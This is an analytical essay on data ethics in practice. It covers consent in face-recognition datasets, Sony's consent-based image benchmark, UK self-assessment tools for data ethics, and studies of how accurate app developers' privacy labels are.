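*Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI in 2020, about two-thirds of them from Europe and North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that 193 of the 480 (40%) said researchers should obtain informed consent before using people's faces in datasets. A similar share wanted to ban real-time face recognition in public places. A year after the withdrawals, most respondents still did not endorse a consent requirement. If values had changed, they seem to have changed more among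 legislators and critics than among the people who did the research. A single survey cannot show a trend, though, and the 40% may have been lower in 2015.

The minority was still far larger than the 8.7% of recent datasets that had consent. One possible explanation is what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a practice they privately dislike because each thinks the others approve. Some researchers may have scraped photographs because everyone else seemed comfortable with it. Testing this would require a survey in which respondents are asked what they thought their colleagues believed.

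*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the priorities of AI practitioners and the public before chatbots became widespread. After attention checks, the study kept 516 of the 743 people recruited to match the US census, 607 of 755 online crowdworkers and 140 of 175 AI practitioners. Each person chose the five most important of 12 values. In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of privacy, performance and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

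Practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did when they considered specific systems. For privacy, the difference that remained after adjusting for background was a modest 0.08, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers such as "very" and "extremely" important. Some of the overall gap reflects who becomes a practitioner. The small numbers of women and Black people in the practitioner sample accounted for about 15% of the lower ratings. Political views accounted for about 27% of the difference over fairness, since 52% of practitioners and 26% of the public described themselves as liberal.

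In one question that resembles IBM's choice, respondents read that making a system fair might require more sensitive data, then said which value developers should put first. A majority across the groups chose privacy over fairness. But the four scenarios concerned medical diagnosis, bank loans, advertising and film recommendations, not face recognition. Most of the practitioners responded to an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. Jakesch and colleagues add that a majority's preference does not show what developers ought to do.

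The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has larger and more recent samples, 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had taken part in AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 55% of each group were concerned about biased decisions.

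None of this shows whether a given practitioner knows what the public expects. A developer who ranks privacy low may know that most people rank it high, and one who ranks it high may wrongly assume that everyone means the same thing by it. A survey could measure this awareness by asking practitioners to predict the public's answers, but Jakesch and colleagues asked people only for their own views. Group averages also predict individual views poorly. In that survey, the scenario and a person's group and background together explained only about 8% of the variation in privacy ratings.

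*From Values to Frameworks* (2026) makes the related criticism that such a survey reveals little about how people reason through a dilemma or why they prefer one value to another. It therefore examines how people who work on AI agents justify their priorities. That is closer to the face researchers' problem, since many of them would have ranked consent highly and still thought that using a public photograph did not require it.

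### Sony's consent-based benchmark

In November 2025 Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, a set of photographs for testing whether software works equally well for different people. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony hired companies to recruit people who would submit pictures of themselves, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Software painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff then checked every image by hand.

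According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants consented to the public release of their images and biometric information, and Sony warned them that someone might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then removes their images, issues a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, asking them to delete it. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend this sort of adaptable design for coping with value change, and DukeMTMC lacked it. Deleting the old copies still depends on users complying with the email, and a withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already produced.

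The consent has other limits. Sony excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California. It does not explain why in the datasheet, but all four states have laws on biometric or consumer data. About 72% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries, where people may find it hard to refuse pay of 12 times the minimum wage. Participants also had to pass a short English test, so they are not representative of their countries.

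Three face verification models, which judge whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". Using the detailed labels, Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in hairstyles, which suggests that developers could make the software less sensitive to changes of hair instead of collecting more women's faces. But Sony's pictures are less varied than those from the web, with people usually centred and close to the camera. On many tasks the models scored better on them than on scraped photographs, so a model that does well on Sony's test could still do badly on ordinary snapshots.

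Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and published just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project over two to three years. Even at $10.75 an image, a dataset the size of the largest in Raji and Fried's survey would cost about $540 million.

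Sony's terms allow people to use the images for testing and for reducing bias, but not for training software in general, so developers still have to get training data elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues tested face verification models including ArcFace, whose developers had trained versions of it on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M.

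## A scored form and a page of questions: two British data ethics tools

In a self-assessment, the people responsible for a project decide whether it meets an ethical or legal standard. The Royal Free trust and the collectors of face photographs judged their own projects before outsiders did, and some of their judgements were wrong. Several British bodies publish tools to make self-assessment more systematic. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, has a form that turns a researcher's answers into a risk score. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, has a single page of unscored questions.

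### Twenty-two items and an average

The form is for people who use data for research and statistics, inside or outside government. Researchers from all sectors use the Authority's sign-off to get access to existing data (Ambrossen, 2024, *The ethics self-assessment*). An economist who wanted to link tax records to school results, for example, would complete the form before seeing either.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidelines on using the ethics self-assessment process* divide 22 items among six principles. Public good has four items, confidentiality and data security five, methods and quality six, legal compliance two, public views and engagement two, and transparency three. For each item, the researcher picks one of three answers, worth 1 (low risk), 2 (average risk) or 3 (high risk), and writes a justification. Seven items also allow "not applicable", which needs a justification too.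 These are the possible answers to four of the items, shortened.

| Item | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal frameworks | The use "is compliant with all relevant legislation" | "Don't know, or unsure" which frameworks are relevant | Frameworks are "unclear or still developing" |
| Public views | The public is "widely supportive" | Support is limited | Views are "negative or unknown" |
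| Consent | People have consented to all stages of the project | No consent, but the researcher can justify this | No consent, and the researcher cannot justify this |
| Biases | Nobody has identified any bias yet | Possible or known bias that the researcher can justify and mitigate | Possible or known bias that the researcher cannot mitigate |

These items are much closer to specifications than the six principles are, but applying them still requires judgement about each case. Someone has to decide, for instance, when a lack of consent is justified. The Authority gives the example of research on large administrative datasets, where asking everyone for consent would be disproportionate. It adds that researchers who proceed without consent should be clear about what the public thinks of the project.

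The form averages the scores and then raises the average for each of four sensitive features that applies: linked datasets, special categories of personal data such as ethnicity or health, patient-level health records, and a focus on legally protected characteristics or disadvantaged groups. In an example from the UK Statistics Authority's *Self Assessment Annotated Guidance* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the form, the weightings raise an average from 1.1 to 1.2.

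The result determines what happens next. A low-risk project may proceed once the Authority's Data Ethics team confirms it. If the risk is average, the researcher must first discuss with the team how to reduce it. If the risk is high and nobody can reduce it, the project should go to an independent committee for a full review.

### Why the average needs tolerance limits

Suppose a researcher scores 1 on 20 items and 3 on the other two, because the law is still developing and nobody knows what the public thinks of the project. Without weightings, the average is (20 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 22, or about 1.18. The best possible average is 1 and the worst is 3, so the result barely reflects two serious problems. Each answer of 3 instead of 1 raises the average by only 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09. If all the other answers were 1, it would take 11 answers of 3 to bring the average to 2.

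The Authority knows that high scores can be "averaged out" in this way, so it gives every item a tolerance limit. An answer that reaches the limit turns red, whatever the average. The researcher should then consider how to reduce the risk, or explain why that is impossible, and discuss it with the Data Ethics team. The most common limit is 3, but for public good it is 2, because researchers should know what good a project will do before they start. The highest possible score is 3, so any answer of 3 reaches its limit, and the form flags both problems in the example.

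Tolerance limits fix the worst fault of the average, but they don't distinguish between large and small problems. Sharing methods and software only internally scores 3, and so does finding a potential harm to people that the researcher cannot mitigate. Both answers add 0.09 to the average and turn red. The average also gives methods and quality three times as much influence as legal compliance, because the form has six items on methods and quality and only two on legal compliance.

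### Problems the researcher has not noticed

Suppose another researcher has the same project but wrongly believes that it complies with the law and that the public widely supports it. This researcher scores 1 on all 22 items, so the average is 1.00 and nothing turns red. The first researcher, who understood the project better, has a worse score and two flags. The scoring can flag only the doubts that researchers have and admit to, not the problems they have missed.

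Researchers can get a better score by not checking for bias. Suppose two researchers build models to predict which job applicants will succeed. One tests the model, finds that it underrates one group and corrects it, which scores 2 for bias. The other never tests the model and can truthfully say that no bias has been identified yet, which earns the better score of 1. In the previous version of the form (UK Statistics Authority, 2021), the best answer was that the research contained no bias, which no researcher could honestly have said without checking.

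The item on legal frameworks has a similar fault. A researcher who doesn't know which laws apply scores 2, while one who has studied them and found them unsettled scores 3. If a score of 3 triggers a flag here, as it usually does, only the better-informed researcher is flagged. The other legal item partly makes up for this, because anyone who has not confirmed that the project is legal scores 3. But anyone who is unsure whether the project needs a legal gateway (a power in legislation that permits access to the data) scores 2 on that item, and someone who knows little about the law could truthfully choose either answer.

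The Authority treats ignorance of public opinion more strictly, scoring unknown views 3, the same as negative ones. In the 2021 version, the worst answer mentioned only negative views. The Authority does not expect a new consultation for every project and accepts opinion polls, literature reviews and engagement on similar projects as evidence. This is sensible, but a poll on medical research in general would not show how patients feel about a hospital sending their records to Google.

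The Authority also changed its definition of ethical risk, from the "negative consequences of unethical actions" in 2021 to the current "perceived likelihood" of such consequences. A researcher who perceives no problem can therefore correctly report a low risk, even if the project is likely to have those consequences.

Other parts of the form depend less on opinion. A project either links datasets or does not, so a confident researcher cannot easily avoid the weighting for linkage. The item on public engagement scores 3 if the researcher has neither done nor planned any, even if the project seems popular.

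These parts might have helped in the Royal Free case, although the form is for research and statistics, so the trust would not have had to use it for a clinical app. If the trust had used it, it would presumably have scored 1 for compliance, since it believed that patients had given implied consent. The weightings for health data would have raised its score. The guidelines also give section 251 of the NHS Act as an example of a legal gateway, which might have led the trust to the approval it never sought. But the best answer on engagement requires regular contact with "the public and/or stakeholders", and the trust could have counted its own clinicians as stakeholders.

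### The people who read the forms

The Authority's strong reply to most of these criticisms is that no project should proceed on the researcher's score alone. Researchers must send every completed form to the Data Ethics team, even when the risk is low, and the Authority may audit the forms later. It recommends that they consult lawyers and discuss the project with senior managers, data owners and, where relevant, press officers. It presents the score as a way to start discussion and says the form will not resolve ethical issues automatically.

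Reviewers can question the written justifications. The annotated guidance warns that a score of 1 with little justification "may raise some eyebrows". A reviewer who reads that the public supports a project can ask for the poll and check its questions. Researchers also have to name their partners and describe how they will share the data, so anyone who did not disclose a transfer to a technology company would have left out required information as well as misjudged the transfer.

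Reviewers still depend on what the researcher writes. According to Ambrossen, the Authority had used the form to review more than 1,000 projects by June 2024, with an average turnaround of one day. Reviewers with that much experience should recognise common problems quickly, but a day is little time to investigate an unfamiliar one. Ambrossen also says the sign-off covers "the appropriate use of the tool", which sounds narrower than approval of the project. Researchers remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements.

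Hard cases can go to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, which the UK Statistics Authority's board agreed to set up in 2014. The committee advises the National Statistician but cannot make decisions. Its members can think of specific harms that someone filling in the form's item on potential harm might miss. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes of 3 March 2026, census staff wanted to try text message reminders in a test covering 220,000 households. Committee members asked about vulnerable people who might have hidden phones, and about people who might be unsettled by an unexpected message. The census team answered that hidden phones' numbers were unlikely to be in the official datasets it would use.

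The committee deals mainly with projects that somebody has already recognised as difficult or novel. If a researcher scores 1 on everything, the project will probably reach the committee only if the Data Ethics team spots a problem. The first reviewers therefore matter more than the committee for catching mistakes that the scoring misses.

The same minutes record a visit from Paul Boyle, who chairs the panel that accredits research projects using de-identified government data. According to the minutes, the panel had become much faster by relying more on precedents and identifying which applications needed its full attention. Mittelstadt partly credits precedents for medicine's success with principles, and they also make decisions more consistent. But a panel that follows an old decision can repeat an old mistake, or miss a change in what people accept, as happened with photographs from the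 web.

### No published check on the scores

The Authority says the form helps to produce "an accurate and consistent estimation" of ethical risks. Neither the Authority nor anyone else appears to have published a comparison of researchers' scores with reviewers'. Gordon (2022), who sat on two of the Authority's advisory and accreditation bodies, wrote in *Enabling ethically appropriate research* that researchers had used the original form "successfully hundreds of times", but gave no measure of success.

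The Authority could test the form by taking a sample of the 1,000 projects already in its records, having two reviewers score each one without seeing the researcher's answers, and comparing the results. The percentage of agreement alone would be misleading, because most answers are probably 1. Suppose researchers and reviewers each gave a 1 to 90% of items and a 2 to the rest, at random. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. If the study found 90% agreement, that would be only (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 44%, of the possible improvement on chance. Statisticians call this share Cohen's kappa.

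Researchers and reviewers could agree perfectly on the scores and still be wrong, because they may share a mistaken belief about the law or the public. Testing the scores' accuracy would require checking what each project went on to do, as researchers have done with app developers' privacy labels. Until someone does this, the scores are best treated as a record of what researchers believed when they applied.

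The form may soon change. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes of 2 December 2025, a new application form will include the ethics questions, so researchers will no longer fill in a separate document. The committee welcomed the efficiency but wanted to keep the "reflective element" of the existing form. It wanted researchers to stop and think, which matters more than whether a project scores 1.05 or 1.18.

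### The Data Ethics Canvas

The Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, published in 2017 and last updated in June 2021, is meant almost entirely for reflection. The single page has 15 bubbles, each with a heading and a few questions about the data, the people affected, the project's impact or possible safeguards. One question is "How will data ethics issues be monitored, discussed and actioned?" A team can start anywhere on the page. The canvas produces no score, so an average cannot hide a serious problem, but nobody outside the team has to read the team's answers.

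The Canvas had 3,525 recorded downloads in 2024, and its users include Barclays and the Co-op. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 people who had used it since the 2021 update. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered why people used the Canvas, how they used it and what they thought it had achieved. The researchers did not ask for details of particular projects, because organisations are often reluctant to disclose them. This probably made people more willing to talk, but it means nobody can check their accounts against the projects.

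Seven of the 22 interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute. (The paper's sector breakdown adds up to only 21.) The researchers found the others through the institute, through earlier interviewees and by searching online for people who had written about the Canvas. Most were "champions" of the tool, often in middle or senior positions, and 12 had helped other organisations use it. The sample was unlikely to include people who had downloaded the Canvas, found it useless and forgotten about it. Two of the three researchers also worked part-time for the institute, though not on the Canvas. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees may have held back criticism.

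The study is therefore better evidence of what the Canvas can do for enthusiastic users than of what it usually does. All the interviewees suggested that it had helped to identify at least some ethical issues. One said that a team might already have considered one or two of the questions in a section "but not the rest", so the page can bring up problems that people had missed. The same interviewee said that technical people who had cared only about the data and the software began to think about ethics after a session with the Canvas, but the researchers did not interview those people themselves.

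Interviewees also described effects on projects. The table counts the people the researchers cite for each.

| Reported effect | Interviewees cited |
|---|---|
| A project went ahead because people saw how to reduce the risks | 5 |
| A consultant recommended how to proceed | 3 |
| A project did not go ahead because it was too risky | 2 |
| The team kept a written list of challenges and referred back to it | 2 |
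| Senior decision-makers received an assessment | 1 |
| The team added items to its risk register | 1 |

These reports came from twelve people, so the effects were not confined to one or two successes. The Canvas seems to have helped projects proceed more often than it stopped them, though the numbers are tiny. That is good if the teams then introduced the safeguards they had identified, but people who ran workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and the researchers found no formal evaluation of what had changed. A hiring company could hold a lively workshop, agree to test its software for bias, then release it untested and still count the workshop as a success.

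Some workshops ended before participants had decided what to do. Several interviewees thought one to three hours was too short for a proper assessment, especially for working out next steps. One remarked that the Canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Most workshops also included only people from inside the organisation. The Royal Free project lacked a patient's point of view, and a workshop of clinicians and engineers could easily have filled in the whole Canvas without one.

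### Guidance against engagement

Worth and colleagues suggest that more detailed instructions would help users of such tools to carry out a thorough assessment, but might put off the people who most need persuading. Interviewees liked the Canvas because it was colourful, short and undemanding. One was wary of any "playbook" because the word "book" implied a lot of reading. Others liked being asked questions instead of being told what was right, because partners with different values could then all use the Canvas.

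The same openness leaves a lot to whoever runs the session. Experienced facilitators dropped sections, rewrote questions and added cases from the organisation's own field. A team without an experienced facilitator has to work out for itself which questions matter. Users picked the parts that seemed relevant, and one who worked mainly with environmental data skipped everything on personal privacy. That may well have been correct, but a team that dismisses a question as irrelevant might have overlooked the reason it matters. Developers who classify their own systems under the law run the same risk.

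The trade-off is plausible, but the study did not test it. It did not compare teams using the Canvas with teams using a longer version, and its interviewees had already chosen a short tool. The Statistics Authority's form suggests that the trade-off depends partly on whether people have a choice. The form has 22 items, each with a written justification, and researchers completed it for more than 1,000 projects because they wanted the data. An organisation that controls access to something valuable can require more work than one that offers a free download. The committee's concern about reflection is still reasonable, because the organisation can't make people think while they do that work.

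A few organisations combined the two approaches. Two interviewees had drawn on the Canvas to create their own frameworks, which made follow-up compulsory. In one case, a workshop persuaded senior staff to introduce ethics activities that required teams to act on the concerns they found. Worth and colleagues favour this arrangement and compare it to the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The timing of such a requirement also matters. The Royal Free trust, for example, completed its privacy assessment only after it had transferred the records.

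These findings suggest that guidelines are hard to apply more because of the organisations using them than because of the texts themselves. Everyone used the same Canvas, but outcomes varied with the time available, who attended and whether anyone present had the authority to change the project. The text still mattered, since several interviewees were unsure how well the Canvas covered AI, and one pointed out that it had nothing on the environment.

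### The government's framework in 2026

The British government has its own framework for public servants, separate from both tools. In *Government updates data ethics framework*, Computer Weekly reported that the government revised it in 2020 after finding "little awareness" of the previous version. The revised *Data Ethics Framework* (2020) contained questions for teams to answer about their project and a self-assessment scoring scale to show which aspects needed more work.

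The UK government replaced that version on 18 December 2025 with its *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), which covers AI explicitly and has seven principles. The Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) explains that the new framework keeps transparency, accountability and fairness, and adds privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability.

The framework comes with a new self-assessment tool, which the government describes as a way to identify risks, share lessons with colleagues and record decisions throughout a project. Neither the launch announcement nor the framework's introduction mentions a scoring scale, so the government seems to have moved from self-scoring towards keeping a record, although the tool may still contain some ratings. A record has an advantage over a score because later readers can see why the team thought the public would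 approve and judge whether the reason was good.

The framework also explicitly addresses conflicts between principles, which an average hides. Its example is demographic data, which can help a team find bias but may reduce people's privacy. The government advises teams to talk to affected communities, consult legal and human rights frameworks, consider whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, and monitor the results. This advice is useful for reaching a decision, but it does not settle how much privacy a given improvement in fairness is worth.

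In November 2026 the UK government still offered the framework and the tool, and stated on its website that any team working on an AI or data-driven project "should" use the tool. This is weaker than its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central government departments to publish information about certain algorithmic tools. The government had planned an updated framework for the first half of 2026, and the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* set April as the date for an interactive version. It is unclear whether either appeared. In August, a separate government guidance finder still described the 2020 version and its scoring scale. Statisticians and social researchers also have the Statistics Authority's form, which the new framework does not replace.

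Before the revision, the Central Digital and Data Office's *Developing frameworks and tools to support responsible data and AI use* (2025) set the goal of a framework that "reliably identifies ethical risks". More than 100 users then gave feedback through surveys, workshops and interviews. This feedback can show whether public servants find the text clear and useful. To test whether the framework identifies risks reliably, the government could give several teams the same project, in which experts had already found problems, and count how many of those problems each team found with and without the framework.

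## Privacy labels written by app developers

Outsiders have checked the privacy labels in app stores many times, unlike the scores on the Statistics Authority's form. Apple and Google require developers to declare what data their apps collect, and the stores display the answers on each app's page. Outsiders can run an app and find out whether it sends, for example, the phone's location to an advertising company. Few other self-assessments by practitioners allow such a direct test.

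### How the labels work

Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a form with 32 data items, such as precise location and email address. For each item the app collects, the developer chooses from six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. The developer also declares whether the data is linked to the user's identity and whether it is used for tracking. An app that collects no data gets the label "Data Not Collected".

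Google followed in 2022 with a form that covers 38 types of data in 14 categories and asks separately what the app collects and what it shares with third parties. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, note that nobody systematically checks these labels against the apps' behaviour. Apple states that it has not verified the labels in its store. Developers have to report what their own code collects and what any third-party code in their apps collects. Most apps contain third-party code because companies give away ready-made code for adverts, analytics or notifications.

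Apple and Google define data collection differently. Apple counts data as collected only if the app sends it off the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for longer than they need to answer the user's request. Google's definition, as first announced, covered any data the app sends off the phone. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of over 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60% declared different practices in each. Because the definitions differ, some of those apps may have been labeled correctly in both stores.

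### Testing labels against traffic

Xiao and colleagues downloaded 366,685 iPhone apps and searched their code for system functions that return sensitive data. They also looked for conflicts between labels and privacy policies. From the apps that either search flagged, they chose 6,332 to run on iPhones. Software pressed buttons in each app for three minutes while the researchers recorded what the phone gave the app and what the app sent out. If the phone gave an app an advertising identifier and the same string then appeared in the network traffic, the app had sent it to someone.

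Of the 5,102 apps that ran properly, 3,423 (67%) did not match their labels. Most of these (3,281) sent data that the label left out. Others declared the data but gave wrong or incomplete purposes. This last finding is less certain because the researchers had to infer the real purposes with a machine learning model.

The 67% figure applies only to apps that the two searches flagged, not to the whole store. The searches flagged about 45% of the apps, so if all the others had accurate labels, the overall rate would be about 30%. The test missed around four in ten of the mismatches that students found by using apps themselves, partly because the software could not get past many login screens. About nine in ten of the mismatches it reported were real.

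An app's network traffic may contradict its privacy label without breaking Apple's rules, because traffic does not show whether anyone kept the data. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, interviewed a developer whose app had the label "Data Not Collected". A user complained that the app collected IP addresses. The developer explained that the app used the addresses to answer requests and did not store them, which made the label correct, but still got a bad review.

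### Testing labels against privacy policies

Most of the larger studies compare labels with privacy policies, which takes less work than running the apps. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called the labels of nearly 80% of the Google Play apps it reviewed false or misleading. According to TechSpot's *Mozilla harshly criticizes Google's Play Store privacy labels in new study*, Mozilla checked 40 of the most popular apps and found severe discrepancies in 16 and moderate ones in 15.

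Later studies used software to read the policies. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, describes one study that covered 474,669 iPhone apps. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) examined Spanish apps. Khatun and Bello used a language model to read the policies of Android apps they collected in August and September 2025.

| Study | Apps | Compared with | Result |
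|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iPhone | Network traffic | 67% had a mismatch |
| Mozilla | 40 on Android | Policies | 78% had a severe or moderate discrepancy |
| Study described in *SoK* | 474,669 on iPhone | Policies | 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy indicating collection |
| *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* | 2,047 on Android | Policies | 71% had at least one inconsistency |
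| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 on Android | Policies | Over 90% had at least one label omission |

A developer writes both the label and the policy, or at least approves them, so these studies compare one self-report with another. When the two differ, the policy may be the inaccurate one. Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, interviewed a developer who used the same policy for every game to avoid writing 20 different ones. A policy like that will mention data that some of the games never collect, so a correct label for those games will seem to omit data.

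An app's privacy label and privacy policy can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Xiao and colleagues sampled 3,668 apps in which they had found no conflict between the two, and 2,346 of them (64%) still sent data that the label didn't disclose.

The figure of over 90% from Khatun and Bello is high partly because each app had 14 chances to show a mismatch, one for each category of data. If a language model misread one entry in 20, about half the apps would appear to have a mismatch even if every label and policy agreed (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). The rate of disagreement per entry is more informative, at 33% for collection and 31% for sharing. Much of the agreement came from categories that neither document mentioned. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only about 31% for collection and 16% for sharing.

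Sharing may look less consistent than it is because the researchers assumed that a company shared everything it collected when its policy said vaguely that it "may share" information. They report, however, that sharing was still less consistent than collection under other assumptions. Another possible reason is that Google's rules exempt some transfers to companies that process data on a developer's behalf. Mozilla thinks Google's definitions of collection and sharing are too narrow. If so, a label can follow the rules and still mislead users because of how the form is worded.

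Studies of AI apps offer less evidence about labels. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) examined apps' traffic, permissions and policies. On labels, it cites a study that compared them with privacy policies for only ten mental health chatbots. Some AI products have had no equivalent of a label. According to *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), OpenAI required a privacy policy for each outside service that a customised version of ChatGPT could call, but none for the customised chatbot as a whole. Users could not see which services it contained, so they did not know which policies to read. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI browser assistants, cites earlier research on browser extensions in general, which found that 92% collected data in ways that contradicted their stated practices.

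### Watching twelve developers fill in the form

Li and colleagues recruited 12 iPhone developers in 2021 without telling them the study was about privacy. Each developer filled in a copy of Apple's privacy label form for an app they had built. An interviewer then looked for mistakes by going through Apple's definitions and the app's third-party code with the developer. Nine of the 12 had made errors, and seven confirmed and corrected theirs during the interview. Eight of the apps already had a published label, and for six of these the developer produced a different label in the study.

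The table counts developers who made each error or had a misunderstanding that could lead to it.

| Error or misunderstanding | Developers | Apple's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treating data as unlinked because it identifies nobody by itself | 8 | Data is linked if the developer stores it with identifying data |
| Reporting too much as tracking | 8 | Tracking means combining data with other companies' data for advertising purposes, or giving it to data brokers |
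| Leaving out what third-party code collects | 6 | Developers must report it |
| Leaving out types of data they store | 3 | Developers must report every type |
| Reporting data they do not store | 3 | Only data they send off the phone and keep counts |
| Reporting what Apple's own services collect | 3 | Developers need not report it |
| Leaving out optional data | 2 | Being optional is not enough for an exemption |
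| Leaving out what happens outside the app | 2 | It counts too |

Misunderstood definitions were the most common cause of errors. Eleven developers relied on their own idea of a term when Apple meant something else, and eight misinterpreted definitions even after reading them carefully. Six had not consulted the guides in which third-party code providers explain what their code collects. One of these six had replaced Google Analytics partly because he could not work out what it collected, and was surprised when the interviewer showed him Google's document explaining it. Eight developers had trouble remembering the definitions or what their own apps did, including one who forgot that the app stored search histories. Most developers had several of these problems, and the researchers did not assign each error to a single cause, so the study cannot show what share of errors each cause produced.

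Inattention is hard to separate from misunderstanding. Apple's definition of tracking was on the screen while the developers worked, but a developer who feels sure what "tracking" means has little reason to read it. One participant said he might have "glanced over it" in real life, so labels written outside the study may contain more errors than those written in it.

### One false label, step by step

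Suppose an app's database has a row for each user, containing a user ID, a phone number and the date of the last login. Li and colleagues asked seven of the developers which of these three kinds of data were linked to the user. All three are, because they are in the same row, but only two developers answered correctly. The other five left out the login date, and two of those five also left out the user ID.

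One participant took linked data to mean "anything that could lead me to a person in real life". Because thousands of people can share a login date, a developer with this belief will tell Apple that it is not linked, and the app's page will list it under "Data Not Linked to You". But the database stores the date beside a phone number, so anyone with access can look up the number and see the date. A user who reads the label will wrongly conclude that the company knows when people log in but not who they are. The label is false even though the developer knew what the database contained and was trying to tell the truth.

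### Honest error and concealment

Some mistakes make an app look worse than it is. Several of the 12 developers reported tracking that never happens, which a developer who wanted to hide something would not do. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* also found both over-reporting and under-reporting in Google's labels. Some of Li and colleagues' participants deliberately declared too much when they were unsure.

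Omissions are more common, however. In 24% of the entries in Khatun and Bello's data, the label left out data collection that the policy mentioned, and in 9.5% the reverse was true. Concealment would produce this pattern, but so would broadly worded policies or developers not knowing what data third-party code collects. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* found inconsistencies more often in public sector apps than in popular commercial apps (80% compared with 68%). Public sector apps usually have less to gain from selling data, which is one reason to doubt that commercial deceit explains most of the pattern.

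Even careful developers can get bad information about the third-party code in their apps. Xiao and colleagues looked for labelling guides for the 30 most popular pieces of third-party code and found 18. They compared the guides with network traffic and judged nine incorrect, four incomplete and one vague. AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company, stated in its guide that its code collected only approximate location, but the researchers saw it receive precise coordinates, so a developer who followed the guide would have published a false label.

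Not every omission has such an excuse. A trade union's app sent members' social security numbers to OneSignal, a company that delivers notifications, and its label did not mention this. OneSignal receives such data only if a developer writes code to send it, so someone on the team must have known about the transfer, though perhaps not that it belonged on the label. Xiao and colleagues also found 347 apps that used data for advertising but listed its purpose as "app functionality" on their labels. They suspect that some developers chose the more acceptable purpose to deceive users. But a developer who relies on adverts for income might sincerely consider them part of how the app functions.

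Network traffic can show that data left the phone, and code analysis can often show whose code sent it, but neither shows what the developer believed. Researchers can learn that from interviews, but developers who conceal data collection are unlikely to describe it to them. A better test would be to tell developers about an error in their label, explain the rule and see who leaves the label unchanged.

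Some developers also lack the information or authority to get a label right. One, who worked on an app with over 500,000 downloads that four organisations were building for a client, thought privacy was someone else's responsibility. In Alsahdi and colleagues' interviews, a developer said that "everybody does little bits and pieces" of the work on labels, so nobody had all the information. Another participant in the 2022 study spent three days working on definitions he was not sure he understood, then had to give the result to a boss who wanted a definite answer. These problems come from how the work is organised, and a clearer form would fix only the last one.

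### Clearer questions and automated help

The best evidence that helping developers makes their privacy labels more accurate comes from *Matcha* (Li, Cranor and colleagues, 2024), a study of a tool for Android developers. The tool searches an app's code for places where it reads personal data or sends it elsewhere, and prompts the developer to answer questions about each one. It replaces broad questions, such as whether the app "collects" data, with narrower ones about what the code reads, where the data goes and what happens to it there. It also fills in what is known about popular third-party code. Twelve developers used the tool on their own apps, and 11 produced a more accurate label than they had with Google's form. They used Google's form first, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

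In early tests, some developers were so confident that they rejected the tool's correct suggestions. The researchers also say that the tool cannot stop anyone who wants to hide data collection, and that it may put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a more complete label makes an app look more invasive than a competitor's. Gardner, Feng and colleagues developed a similar tool for Apple's labels, described in *Helping Mobile Application Developers Create Accurate Privacy Labels*. They also blame inaccurate labels on third-party code and developers' lack of privacy expertise.

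None of this research isolates the effect of clearer definitions. Seven developers in the 2022 study corrected their labels after reviewing Apple's definitions, but an interviewer was there to point out the problems. Eight misinterpreted definitions they had read carefully, so better wording would probably help, though not for developers who never read the definitions.

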